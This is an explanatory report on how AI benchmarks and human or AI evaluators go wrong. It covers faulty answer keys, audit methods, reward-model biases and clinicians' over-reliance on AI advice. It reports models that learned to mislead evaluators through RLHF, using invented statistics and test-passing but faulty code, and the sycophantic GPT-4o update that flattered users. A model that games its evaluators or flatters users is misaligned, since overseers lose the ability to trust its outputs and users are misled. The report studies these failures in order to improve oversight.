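Experts often don't notice what a question leaves out, because they fill the gap from their own knowledge. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* that the specialists who write tasks are the least likely to spell out their assumptions. One SWE-bench Verified problem required a change to a diagram tool, and its tests imported a function called get_annotation. The description never mentioned that name, so a programmer who solved the problem but called the function something else would fail. A reviewer who has just read the original fix already knows the name and can easily overlook that it is missing from the description.

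Reviewers are more likely to notice faults in a question if they have to answer it themselves. GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, includes a question only if two independent experts answered it correctly. An AI auditor built by Wang and colleagues found major faults in 5 of those questions, or 2.5%, compared with 137 of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, or 27%. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so the review method may not explain the whole gap.

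HLE's reviewers also did not have to verify a question's full rationale if that would take more than five minutes. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question. That is rarely enough time to check whether the answer to a graduate-level question is right, though it may be enough to judge whether the question is clearly worded.

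HLE's incentives favoured difficult questions. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and offered co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question. A question could go forward only if the models failed to give the contributor's answer, so a contributor whose answer was wrong had an advantage over one whose answer was right, even if both were honest.

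This filter can turn a low error rate into a high one. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and that the models' answers never matched it. All 3,500 would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to human reviewers. The reviewers would then need to catch about 80% of the wrong answers to bring the error rate down to 7%.

### What a 6% error rate does to scores

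Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 60 of them. A model that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A model can score higher only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong key, a the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and m the share of faulty questions on which it gives the key's wrong answer. Then

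score = (1 − e)a + em

Model A gets 96% of the questions with correct answer keys right, and gives the key's wrong answer on 5% of the others. Model B gets 94% of the correctly keyed questions right but gives the key's wrong answer on half of the others, perhaps because it saw the answers in training.

| | Correct on 940 sound questions | Marked correct on 60 faulty questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
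| Perfect model | 940 | 0 | 94.0% |
| Model A | 902 | 3 | 90.5% |
| Model B | 884 | 30 | 91.4% |

B ranks above A although A is the better model. With these values of m, B would rank higher whenever A's lead on the sound questions was less than about 2.9 points. The leading models on an old benchmark often have scores closer than that. If two models scored 50% and 70% instead, the same faults would not change their order.

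Real rankings have changed by more than this. A team that re-checked GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths problems, found 88 invalid questions among the 997 that Truong and colleagues later used. Among the models Truong's group compared, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the revision and second afterwards.

Some models also seem to match wrong answer keys unusually often. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested reward models, which learn from preference data to score other models' outputs. On questions that seemed to have a wrong key, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B matched the key 78% of the time, against 38% for its peers. Its training data may have included the benchmarks' answers, or its developers may have tuned it to them. Land and Bikel could not tell which, because the developers have not released the training data for that version.

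The example also shows why reviewers can save time by starting with questions that strong models fail. Model A's answers differ from the key on 95 questions, and the key is wrong on 57 of those. A reviewer who checks only those 95 will therefore find a faulty key in 60% of them, compared with 6% of all questions. OpenAI used this approach when it chose to review the 138 problems that o3 often failed.

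But this method can't find questions on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer. A reviewer who started from model B's failures would see only half the wrong answers in the key. The method also mostly corrects faults that lower scores and leaves those that raise them, such as tests that accept incomplete code, so scores on the repaired benchmark will tend to be too high.

### Flagging questions by the pattern of answers

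An unusual pattern of right and wrong answers across models may point to a faulty benchmark question. If the five weakest of ten models match the answer key on a question and the five strongest don't, the key is probably wrong.

Truong and colleagues derive this test from a common assumption, that a model's total score contains all the information its answers give about its ability. If so, the chance of a correct answer must follow the Rasch model from educational testing:

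P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − z)))

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the question's difficulty, and e is Euler's number. The chance of a correct answer always rises with ability. A model that gets one question right is therefore more likely to get any other right, and results on each question should correlate positively with results on the others and with the total score. The researchers calculate three such statistics for each question and send the most anomalous questions to human experts.

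Across nine benchmarks, experts found clear faults in up to 84% of the flagged questions. This is the method's highest precision, and it doesn't measure how many faulty questions the method missed. On GSM8K, where the researchers had a list of invalid questions, their statistics flagged those questions better than simpler measures did, such as how much the models disagreed. Many of the first questions checked were faulty, but the rate then fell quickly, and no single statistic flagged every faulty question.

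The assumption that a benchmark measures a single ability can also fail. If a benchmark mixes mathematics with Thai, models that are strong in one may be weak in the other, so a sound question may look suspicious.

Land and Bikel use a more flexible curve from the same field, called item response theory:

P(match with the key) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The new b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The weakest models match the key with probability c, perhaps by guessing, and the strongest with probability d. The researchers fit the curve to each question twice, once with d fixed at 1, so that stronger models match the key more often, and once with d fixed at 0, so that they match it less often. If the curve with d at 0 fits the results better, the researchers add the question to the list for review.

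One study used results from 114 models to look for suspicious questions in seven benchmarks with about 21,000 questions. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% had a wrong key. In one, the answer marked as preferred claimed that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings. Many faults came from automatic labelling rules that rewarded a superficial feature of the answer. Others were copied unchanged from older benchmarks. Some questions had no single best answer.

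The list contained 874 questions, of which about 710 (81%) had a wrong answer key or no single best answer. So did about 550 (3%) of the roughly 18,300 questions left off the list. The list therefore included a little over half of the faulty questions.

However, all these figures depend on GPT-5.4, which judged each key after reading other models' arguments for and against it. Checking so many questions by hand was impractical. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models hardly changed the ranking of suspicious questions. But if strong models make the same mistake, their answers will all contradict a correct key, and GPT-5.4 may also judge that key wrong.

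The method can flag sound questions. It flagged six of the 165 GPQA questions it tested, all of which Land and Bikel treated as correct because experts had validated them. On the flagged questions, the weaker models guessed almost at random, while the stronger ones settled on a plausible wrong option. A wrong answer key can produce the same pattern, so an expert still has to look at the question. The method also needs many models. Precision among the 100 most suspicious questions fell from 98% with all 114 models to 85% with 15 and 71% with seven.

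### AI agents that inspect the questions

An AI agent can also find faults by reading each task. Wang and colleagues built one, Auto Benchmark Audit, using Claude Opus 4.7. It reads the instructions, the tests or answer key and any supporting files, then assesses whether five competent specialists who saw only the instructions could reliably pass. It reports a major fault if nobody could work out what the task requires or if the tests reject correct solutions, but it does not count a clear task as faulty for being hard.

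The researchers ran the review on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, at about $0.60 per task. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The rate of major faults ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety and alignment.

The researchers compared the agent's findings with corrections that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had made without seeing the audit. The agent had found 14 of the 21 faults they corrected (67%), or 17 (81%) including partial matches. Of the agent's 24 findings on those tasks, 58% matched a correction, or 71% including partial matches. These percentages understate its precision because the maintainers had not fixed every fault. The researchers also checked 11 findings on other tasks by hand and confirmed eight.

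Human reviewers also checked 56 of the major faults the agent had reported across 12 prominent benchmarks. They confirmed 91% at least in part, including 73% in full.

These results allow a rough correction of the headline rate of 25.7%. If 73% of the flagged tasks are faulty, the agent has correctly identified faults in about 19% of all tasks. If it also finds only two-thirds of faulty tasks, the true rate is 0.257 × 0.73 / 0.67, or about 28%, which is close to the headline rate because false alarms and misses nearly cancel out. But the two-thirds figure comes from one benchmark, and from a version of the audit that used an earlier model and gave it records of AI agents attempting the tasks. The headline audit had no such records.

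Without those records, the agent may miss much more. It reported major faults in only 21 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, whereas OpenAI's engineers had found serious faults in at least 82. Even if all 21 reports were correct, the agent found at most about 26% of the tasks with serious faults. Counting the 36 tasks in which it reported only minor faults would raise that limit to 70%, so some of the difference may be due to what each team considered serious. For coding benchmarks, at least, the reported rate of 14.1% is probably too low.

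The figure for safety and alignment is much less certain, because none of the 12 benchmarks that people checked came from that field. The agent found major faults in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards, but in only 6 of 200 in SAGE-Eval. When the agent flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the cause is more likely to be one repeated mistake, or the agent misunderstanding the format, than hundreds of separate errors. Without the four benchmarks with rates near 90% or above, the overall rate would still be about one-third. A human check of a few dozen of the agent's findings in this field would show how far to trust the figure.

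People and agents also notice different faults. For SWE-Bench Pro, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which gave 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own view before seeing the AI analysis, which gave the 249 mentioned earlier. The engineers were more than twice as likely to identify weak tests as the main problem (9.4% of the benchmark against 4.1%). But neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the 30% estimate leaves out any faults in those. Having engineers review a random sample of them would show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

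## How people judge model outputs

An answer key can't be used to grade a letter of complaint or a summary of a patient's history, because many different versions would be acceptable. Developers therefore ask people to judge such outputs, usually by choosing the better of two or by scoring each one against written criteria, called a rubric. Developers use these judgments to compare models, to decide whether to release one and, as preference data, to train the next. A mistake that evaluators make consistently can therefore change how later models behave.

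### Choosing the better of two

In a pairwise comparison, an evaluator sees two outputs for the same request and picks one. On the public site Chatbot Arena, for instance, users type a request, read answers from two models and say which is better. Evaluators need to agree only on which answer they prefer, not on what deserves four points out of five.

The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, turns these choices into scores:

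P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the scores of A and B, and the software looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most likely. The formula gives the same curve as the Rasch model for benchmark questions, with the opponent's score in place of the question's difficulty. Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points means 88%. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared A with C. A developer can therefore rank dozens of models without testing every pair.

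*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) explains that reward models use the same formula. Developers train a reward model until the answers people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

A single scale hides some disagreements. If 70% of users always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones, short answers get a lead of about 0.85 points. They would get the same lead if every user preferred short answers 70% of the time. The scores are also relative, so one answer scores higher even when both are wrong.

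### Scoring against a rubric

An evaluator using a rubric can fail both answers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric-based benchmark from the coding company Cognition. More than 20 maintainers, the people who decide which changes a software project accepts, wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They marked some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse any change that failed one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution gets a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

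One task was to add a function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the other lines straight to the error output. The printed text was the same, but if someone later changed where the function sends its text, the warning would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution failed. Another maintainer might have called it a minor flaw, but when one person writes the rubric, every solution is graded by that person's opinion.

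Cognition has the task's author test the rubric before using it. The author imitates a lazy programmer and tries to get a wrong or incomplete solution accepted, then writes a valid but unusual solution to see whether the rubric rejects it. The author also writes four solutions of different quality to check that their scores spread between 0 and 100%. Planting known errors to measure a reviewer's detection rate follows the same idea.

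### Blinding, order, time and sources

Blinding means hiding who or what produced an output, so that evaluators can't favour a familiar name or mark down work because a machine wrote it. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers to review code changes without telling them whether a person or a model had written them. Blinding can fail if evaluators recognise the work, and METR notes that some of its reviewers may have seen the human-written changes before.

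Evaluators may lean towards whichever answer comes first. The clearest figures on this concern AI evaluators. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, and found that swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Randomising the order stops this bias from favouring one side, but an evaluator who always picks the first answer still adds only noise. Showing each pair in both orders, as *TASTE* did with the models, exposes such evaluators.

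Evaluators who lack time or can't see the sources can judge only whether an answer sounds right. A radiologist who reads a draft report without the X-ray may notice a contradiction but not a missed fracture. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave evaluators only three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was correct. Evaluators could see the passage and a model's argument for one of the answers. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), which takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Even when the model had not yet learned from human approval, evaluators were wrong 41% to 43% of the time, while random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

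### Code that passes its tests

Maintainers care about more than whether code works, because they have to maintain it. METR compared their judgments with automatic test results on SWE-bench Verified, the set of real bug reports whose faulty tests OpenAI later criticised. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models from 2024 and 2025. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the changes easier to accept. After adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions, METR found that they would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests.

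Many of the rejected changes were merely badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere in the project or did not properly fix the reported bug. Automatic tests had missed all of these faults. An earlier study of 18 tasks from two large projects, METR (2025), also found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but that nobody could use without fixing its tests, formatting or general quality.

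METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a rate of 34% counts as 50%. On average, acceptance was 35 percentage points below the automatic score before this adjustment and 24 points below it afterwards. The adjustment is fair only if maintainers reject good AI-written code as often as good human-written code and never accept bad code. If they accept some bad changes, the true gap is wider than 24 points.

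Maintainers also rated about 85% of the human-written changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable, so they may have disagreed mostly about finishing touches. They worked without the automatic style checks and tests they normally rely on, which may have made them more cautious.

METR found little sign of the opposite error, in which tests reject good code. Maintainers reviewed code changes that had failed the tests for 27 bugs and found a valid fix for only one of those bugs. With so few bugs, however, the true share could be as high as 19%, and OpenAI's engineers found serious faults in at least 16% of the benchmark's problems.

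The models had one attempt each, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments. METR therefore doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models could do, and all five models are now out of date. But a developer who assumes that a test score of 60% means maintainers would accept 60% of the code will be much too optimistic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

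People can also notice a problem that nobody has written a test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's account of how it came to release the update.

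Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic evaluations, had experienced staff talk to the model, and gave it to a small group of users. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the staff said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy either. OpenAI released the update despite the staff's concerns because users had responded well. The rollout began on 24 April. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

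The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour agreeable answers. The trial with users also counted these ratings, so the favourable metrics were less independent of the training than they looked. The expert testers were the only reviewers in this case looking for something other than approval or test scores.

OpenAI has since promised to let qualitative concerns block a release even when the metrics are good. Whether this works depends partly on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well, which OpenAI does not report. If they do so before most releases, managers will learn to ignore them. An easier response to a vague doubt is to ask the tester for examples and build a small test from them. In this case, a few dozen conversations in which a user proposes something unwise might have been enough.

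### Length, format and flattery

Ordinary evaluators also tend to prefer longer answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) examined about 50,000 comparisons by Chatbot Arena users. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Users also tended to prefer answers with lists, bold text and exclamation marks. GPT-4, judging another dataset, favored longer answers more strongly, with an average of 325 words for the answers it preferred and 239 for those it rejected.

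These averages don't prove that people are biased, since a longer answer may contain more useful information. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to separate bias from usefulness by rewriting answers to change mainly one feature, such as by adding jargon while keeping the length about the same. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Overall, people slightly preferred the answers that hadn't been rewritten (an average correlation of −0.12 between the features and their choices), while reward models preferred the rewritten ones (+0.36). Across all five features, the preference models disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time.

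A reward model trained on human choices can learn a preference that people don't share. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have chosen many of those answers because a knowledgeable writer had produced them. The training data records the choice but not the reason for it, so the reward model may learn to score jargon highly. When the researchers changed the jargon and little else, reward models' preferences differed from people's more than half the time.

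People do seem to like lists. When only one of two answers had a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs. But even a mild preference can grow during training, because it is easier to add a list than to improve the content. Zhang and colleagues added comparisons, equal to 0.7% of the original data, in which the answer with a list always won. The reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 77.5%.

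People chose the flattering version of an answer in only about half of the rewritten pairs, while AI judges chose it in about 75% to 85%. The experiment can't show whether people reward agreement with their own opinions, because the researchers generated the opinions in the requests, such as one calling modern art lazy, and the evaluators may not have shared them. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are rating replies to their own opinions, and OpenAI's experience suggests that many people do reward agreement.

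Asking about specific qualities may help. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format preferences in a dataset whose labels came from separate scores for helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty and following instructions. GPT-4 gave those scores, so the method might work less well with people. Developers can also correct the reward model directly. Bharadwaj and colleagues added training pairs that ranked the version with the unwanted feature lower, but this cut disagreement with people only from 39.4% to 32.5%.

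### Models that learn to convince evaluators

Training on approval can also make wrong answers harder to spot. Wen and colleagues tested this in 2024 with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers collect human judgements, train a reward model to imitate them, and adjust the main model to earn higher rewards. Some wrong answers convince evaluators, and the worry is that RLHF makes these more common.

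The researchers used one small open model to answer reading questions and another to solve programming problems. For reading, they tried two reward models, one based on human judgements of similar arguments and one on Chatbot Arena choices. They didn't have enough human judgements of programs to train a reward model for programming. In a pilot study, evaluators mostly ran a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem.

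They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew the programming language Python. These evaluators judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. They had three minutes per reading answer and ten per program, could run the programs on tests of their own, and earned more for correct judgements. The training raised their approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more often correct. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted many more of the wrong answers:

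| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena choices | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators therefore caught about 52% of faulty programs, down from about 70%. Out of 1,000 faulty programs, they would have approved 479 instead of 296.

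After training, the model's wrong answers to reading questions became more convincing because it supported them with invented statistics or well-chosen fragments of the passage. It also defended the same answer throughout, whereas the earlier version sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Wrong programs usually failed the first test an evaluator wrote before training, but some passed all of the evaluator's tests afterward. The code was also more tangled, so evaluators who couldn't follow it had to rely on those tests.

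Evaluators were no less careful with programs from the trained model. They spent slightly longer on them, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the imperfect reward had led the models to mislead people.

These were small models from 2023, and evaluators given an hour instead of three minutes would surely have caught more errors. The programming result also depends on a reward the researchers designed to resemble hurried human checking. Later evidence is less direct but comes from more widely used systems. The GPT-4o update showed that a model trained partly on user approval could please users while behaving worse, although OpenAI did not measure whether people accepted more false statements. The reward models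 that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in 2025 favoured vague answers, which are harder to prove wrong.

A developer could track this problem by keeping a set of questions with known answers and measuring the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept after each round of training. If approval rises but correctness doesn't, the model has probably become more convincing. Reading a few outputs is a poor substitute because the reader may be convinced too. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing in their study.

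### How often experts agree

Even experts often disagree about open-ended work. For TASTE, Baig and colleagues asked 10 AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and Baig and colleagues used the scores to infer which of two proposals each researcher preferred. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

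The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. To check whether this had improved their judgements or only made each pair agree more with each other, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's scores with those of the two who had not taken part in that discussion. Discussion did not raise overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Among judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, however, agreement was 59% before the discussion and 68% after it.

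The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched that researcher's preference 60% of the time, and the other models were close to chance. The 77% figure applies only to these pairs, which Baig and colleagues selected because one researcher saw a clear difference, so agreement between researchers on ordinary pairs is probably much lower.

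Agreement is also different from accuracy. If one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p, then two researchers agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 77% then implies that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, 68% implies 80%, and the original 53% implies only 62%. But if researchers share a mistaken view about which techniques work, they will agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. And if the better proposal depends on what someone values, a researcher's chance of being right has no clear meaning.

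Recordings of the discussions suggest that more time or information could settle some of the disagreements. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 6% both found the text confusing, and in 9% one did not know about relevant earlier work. A slower reading or a conversation can fix most of these. But 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings, and 21% came from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count. Averaging the scores in those cases would hide a real difference of opinion.

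The researchers had about six minutes per proposal for their first reading. More time might have prevented some misreadings, but they still would not have known how an untried experiment would turn out.

### AI graders and AI critics

Because human evaluation is slow and expensive, developers often have an AI model grade outputs and use people to check the grader. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI systems that act in the physical world respond to risks, two experts independently scored 400 responses and then settled their disagreements. Each response had to identify the source of the risk and an appropriate next action, and sometimes had to ask a question or state a safety constraint. Of the several AI graders tested, GPT-5 came closest to the experts' agreed scores.

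The experts passed 193 of the 400 responses, so a grader that passed everything would agree with them 48% of the time and have a kappa of 0. Comparing a grader's verdicts with the experts' shows whether it applies the rubric as they do, but not whether the rubric leaves out something important, because both would leave it out.

Human scores can also correct a grader's results. Suppose that, on a sample that experts have checked, an AI grader accepts 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. If it then accepts 70% of a larger set, the share of good outputs in that set is

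(0.70 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) ≈ 67%

This correction stops working if the outputs change. Suppose a developer trains the model to produce outputs the grader accepts, and the grader now accepts 40% of bad outputs while the true share of good ones stays at 67%. The grader will accept about 77% of all outputs, and the old correction will put the share of good ones at 76%. Developers therefore need new human scores after each round of training, ideally from people who have not seen the grader's verdicts.

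An AI model can also point out possible faults for a person to check. It can write test cases, break a long answer into parts or argue for the opposing answer. Cognition asks its coding agent, Devin, to look for ways to cheat a new rubric before anyone uses it. Wen and colleagues reviewed experiments with such help in 2024 and noted that most had not tested it on subtle errors that mislead people.

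Adding a critic to a human evaluator doesn't guarantee a better result than using the critic alone. Let a be the share of errors the AI flags, r the share of those correct flags that the person upholds, and s the share of the AI's misses that the person finds. If the person makes the final decision, the combined detection rate is

ar + (1 − a)s

Suppose the AI flags 80% of errors and a person working alone would catch 60%. When they work together, the person upholds 75% of the AI's correct flags and finds 25% of the errors it missed. The combined rate is 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65%, which is better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, because the person finds an additional 5% of all errors but wrongly rejects the AI's flags on 20%.

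A person and an AI together detect more errors than the AI alone only when the person finds more errors that the AI missed than they wrongly dismiss from its flags. This becomes harder as the AI improves. If the AI flags 95% of errors, even a person who finds all the rest must uphold more than about 95% of its correct flags. The person may still be useful, because an AI that flags many errors may also raise many false alarms, which people can dismiss.

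When the AI is the weaker judge, people risk losing accuracy by trusting it too much. An evaluator who is right on 77% of the TASTE pairs would fall to about 71% if they adopted a model's answers on a random third of the pairs and the model was right 60% of the time. A developer should therefore measure the accuracy of the person, the AI and the combination on the same items before deciding how to use them.

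If detections are lost mainly because people dismiss correct flags, a second person can review the dismissed flags. In the example above, a second person who upheld 75% of the correct flags that the first had dismissed would raise the combined detection rate from 65% to 80%, the same as the AI alone. If the AI wrongly flagged 10% of correct outputs and each person upheld a fifth of the false alarms they saw, 3.6% of correct outputs would still be wrongly flagged after both reviews.

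## What changes when the reviewer sees the AI's answer

A reviewer who sees an AI's answer may use it to correct their own mistake, or may adopt a mistake they would have avoided alone. Experts often ignore advice that is better than their own judgement, so making them more suspicious of the AI can lower accuracy.

### Wrong advice and missing warnings

Automation bias causes two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a radiologist signs a draft report that describes a fracture the patient doesn't have. An omission error is missing a problem that the system did not flag, such as a real fracture that the draft leaves out. Omission errors are harder to prevent because the draft contains no false sentence to check against the image. To find the missing fracture, the radiologist has to search the whole image as though there were no draft.

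Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain both through attention. In the studies they reviewed, people monitored automated systems poorly when manual tasks competed for their attention. Researchers call this complacency, but it doesn't require laziness or a belief that the machine is always right. A radiologist with 40 scans waiting has to ration attention, and a scan with a plausible draft seems to need less of it. The radiologist may then fail to look for what the draft omits, or may look at evidence against it without giving that evidence much thought.

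One experiment partly supports this account. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. They had a time limit for half the images. Under time pressure, wrong advice did not overturn correct estimates more often, but the estimates it did overturn ended up further from the truth.

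The researchers also examined how far the AI's number pulled the experts' estimates. A common measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and then answers 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give outside advice a weight of about 0.3, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, and general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI gave it about 0.54. The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, and more under time pressure. This can be reasonable, since it makes sense to average two independent estimates that are equally good. To tell good reliance from bad, a researcher also needs to know who was right.

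### Measuring both mistakes

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer and citations from an AI assistant called CORA, and could change their minds. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The paper's counts give this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

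| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician abandoned the correct answer in 17 of 48 cases (35%, the rate of harmful switches). When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, the physician failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of 171 cases (36%, the rate of missed corrections). Someone who always followed the AI would score 100% on harmful switches and 0% on missed corrections, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse. Papers often report the complements of these rates as relative self-reliance (here 64.6%) and relative AI reliance (64.3%).

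CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), so the physicians did worse with CORA than it would have done alone. They corrected 31 of its mistakes but got 67 decisions wrong that CORA got right.

The rate of harmful switches depends on the denominator. The 17 here are 35% of the cases in which a harmful switch was possible, but 2.3% of all decisions. Rosbach and colleagues report a rate of about 7% for their pathologists and cite 6% to 11% from earlier medical studies, but such rates are comparable only if the studies used the same denominator.

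Both rates describe reviewers' habits, but the benefit also depends on how often the AI could correct or mislead them. CORA could correct 171 decisions and mislead on 48. Physicians with the same habits would lose accuracy if an AI could correct them in fewer than about 55 cases for every 100 in which it could mislead them. That might happen with a skin disease that physicians diagnose well and the AI diagnoses poorly.

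Hospitals can't calculate either rate unless reviewers record an answer before they see the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, finds limited research on how valid they are across fields.

### Experts who followed wrong advice

Training in AI doesn't prevent deference. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians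 Wrong*.

Physicians with the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and those with good ones scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points. If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered ones was about 28 points. Because the comparison group had good advice rather than none, some of the difference may come from lacking helpful advice, and we can't tell from the trial how much the flawed advice lowered scores compared with no advice.

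The same problem affects a well-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

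Bad AI advice can also leave reviewers less accurate than they would be without it. In an experiment reported by McKnight's Senior Living, clinicians diagnosed 73.0% of cases correctly without help. A deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points, while a sound AI raised it by only 2.9 points.

Researchers found larger effects in both directions in a study of 450 nursing students and about a dozen licensed nurses, which they describe in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted percentage risk of an emergency, with notes highlighting relevant data, or with both. Good performance meant higher concern for patients who really had emergencies. The participants did 53% to 67% better than unaided when the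 predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

A 100% loss on this scale means the nurses no longer distinguished emergencies from other cases, and a larger loss means they rated emergencies lower than other cases. If a nurse normally rated emergencies three points higher, a 120% loss would mean rating them 0.6 points lower. These figures come from the most extreme cases and mostly from students, so they don't predict average performance on a ward. But the AI did badly on some cases that unaided nurses found easy, and its predictions made the nurses get those wrong too.

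### When the label matters

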